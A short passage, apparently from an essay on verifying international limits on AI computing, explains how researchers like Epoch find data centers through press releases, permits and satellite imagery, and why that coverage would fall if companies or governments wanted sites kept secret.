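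Outside researchers also depend for their best leads on people who aren't hiding anything. Epoch learns about sites from press releases, permits and executives' public statements. If an agreement limited computing, a company that intended to break it would stop publicizing its sites, and a government that wanted to help the company could close its permit database. Epoch reached its 46% coverage while companies were competing to announce the biggest data center. Its coverage would probably be much lower for sites that somebody wanted to keep secret.

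Researchers also depend on companies that can stop selling them images, as Planet did with new images of the Middle East during the Iran war. Free Sentinel-2 images would still show a large construction site, but they are too coarse for counting cooling fans, so researchers could not say how many chips the site might hold.
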